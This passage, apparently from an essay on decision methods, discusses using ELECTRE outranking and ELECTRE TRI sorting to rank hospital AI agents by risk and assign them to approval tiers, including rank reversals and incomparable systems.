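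The hospital now buys a spelling assistant, V. A person approves each of its corrections, anyone can undo them, and they affect one user at a time, but V adjusts its own settings within limits. Its ratings are (1, 1, 1, 2). With V on the list, X scores about 0.42 and Y scores 0.5, so Y now ranks first even though nothing about X or Y has changed. Y is worse than V on all four dimensions, while X is worse than V on only three, because X's rules never change. A plain average of codes cannot produce this reversal, since each agent's score depends only on its own ratings.

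Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged the models' ranks on accuracy, speed and brevity. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models. After they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it worsened only Claude 3 Opus's speed rank. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

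Most ELECTRE methods also allow reversals. Figueira and colleagues reply that a reversal is useful because it shows that the comparison was fragile, and that a stable ranking may rest on meaningless numbers. The second point is a fair criticism of averaging arbitrary codes. The first helps only an organisation that repeats the comparison with different sets of agents. A hospital that ran it once, after buying the spelling assistant, would see Y in first place and have no reason to doubt the result.

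### What to do with incomparable systems

With equal weights, Y's average is a quarter of a point higher than X's, but the averages don't show that each system is worse than the other on two dimensions. Calling the systems "incomparable" shows that conflict. It also differs from calling them tied, because the hospital can address tied systems in either order but should look more closely at incomparable ones.

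However, the verdict depends partly on the threshold. At 0.5 instead of 0.6, X and Y outrank each other and so tie, although their ratings conflict just as much. And if the engineers have time for only one system this month, somebody still has to choose which. The hospital could return to its earlier judgements that irreversible harm matters more than changing rules and that supervision matters at least as much as reach. Those judgements put X first. I think the best use of outranking for a ranked list is to pick out the pairs that need such judgements, so that staff do not have to make them for every pair.

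Gordienko and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for circles. If majorities do not give a full ranking, the analyst checks whether one option beats every other. If none does, the analyst takes the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, then chooses among them by the criterion that matters most for the application. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. For the hospital, the shortlist would contain the agents to review first.

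### Sorting agents into approval tiers

Often the hospital only needs to know which controls X and Y each require, not whether X is riskier than Y. ELECTRE TRI is the method in this family for that task. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, explain that it compares each option with reference profiles, which describe either the boundary of a class or a typical member. An agent's tier therefore does not depend on which other agents the hospital owns, and there are no circles or reversals.

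For approvals, it makes sense to reverse the comparison and ask whether an agent is at least as *safe* as the boundary, so that a bad rating can veto a lenient tier. Suppose the boundary is an imaginary agent rated medium on every dimension, and an agent needs a board decision unless it is at least as safe as the boundary on dimensions that carry at least 0.6 of the weight. With equal weights, every agent with two or more high ratings goes to the board. That includes both X and Y, so nobody has to decide between them. Of the 81 possible sets of ratings, 33 would need a board decision, whereas the maximum rule puts 65 in its top class.

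With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, X still has to go to the board, but Y does not, because it is no worse than medium on autonomy and difficulty, which have a combined weight of 0.7. If the hospital wants the board to see every agent that rewrites its own instructions without review, it can give that rating a veto, which sends Y to the board too. Staff can set the boundary separately for each dimension, and recoding the levels doesn't change the result as long as they recode the boundary as well.

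An agent and a boundary can still be incomparable. For example, an unwatched agent that takes irreversible actions but has a narrow reach and fixed rules is rated (3, 3, 1, 1). With equal weights, it is at least as safe as the medium profile on half the weight, and the profile is at least as safe as the agent on the other half. The "pessimistic" version of ELECTRE TRI sends this agent to the board, while the "optimistic" version lets it through because the boundary is not clearly safer. The hospital has to choose a version in advance, and the pessimistic one seems right for an agent that can destroy records unobserved.

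### Few applications to AI

According to Figueira and colleagues, analysts have used ELECTRE methods for hazards with limited data, including nanomaterials and the ground above old mines. *Multi-criteria decision model inference and application in information security risk classification* (van der Meer, 2012) uses ELECTRE TRI to sort organisations into risk classes by their characteristics and the results of a technical assessment. Van der Meer collected examples of organisations with their classes and used an optimisation program to find weights and class boundaries that fitted them, rather than asking anyone for weights. A hospital could do the same with agents that its board has already discussed. But a good fit would show only that the model reproduces the board's decisions, and the board might have been wrong about which agents do harm.

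No published scheme for rating the risks of AI agents appears to use outranking, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would track harm better than an average does. The comparison by Gordienko and colleagues comes closest, but it examines how consistent the rankings are and includes no record of harm. Outranking is also rare in other kinds of official ratings. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* describes ELECTRE and PROMETHEE as mainly academic tools and reports no known use of either in an official composite indicator.
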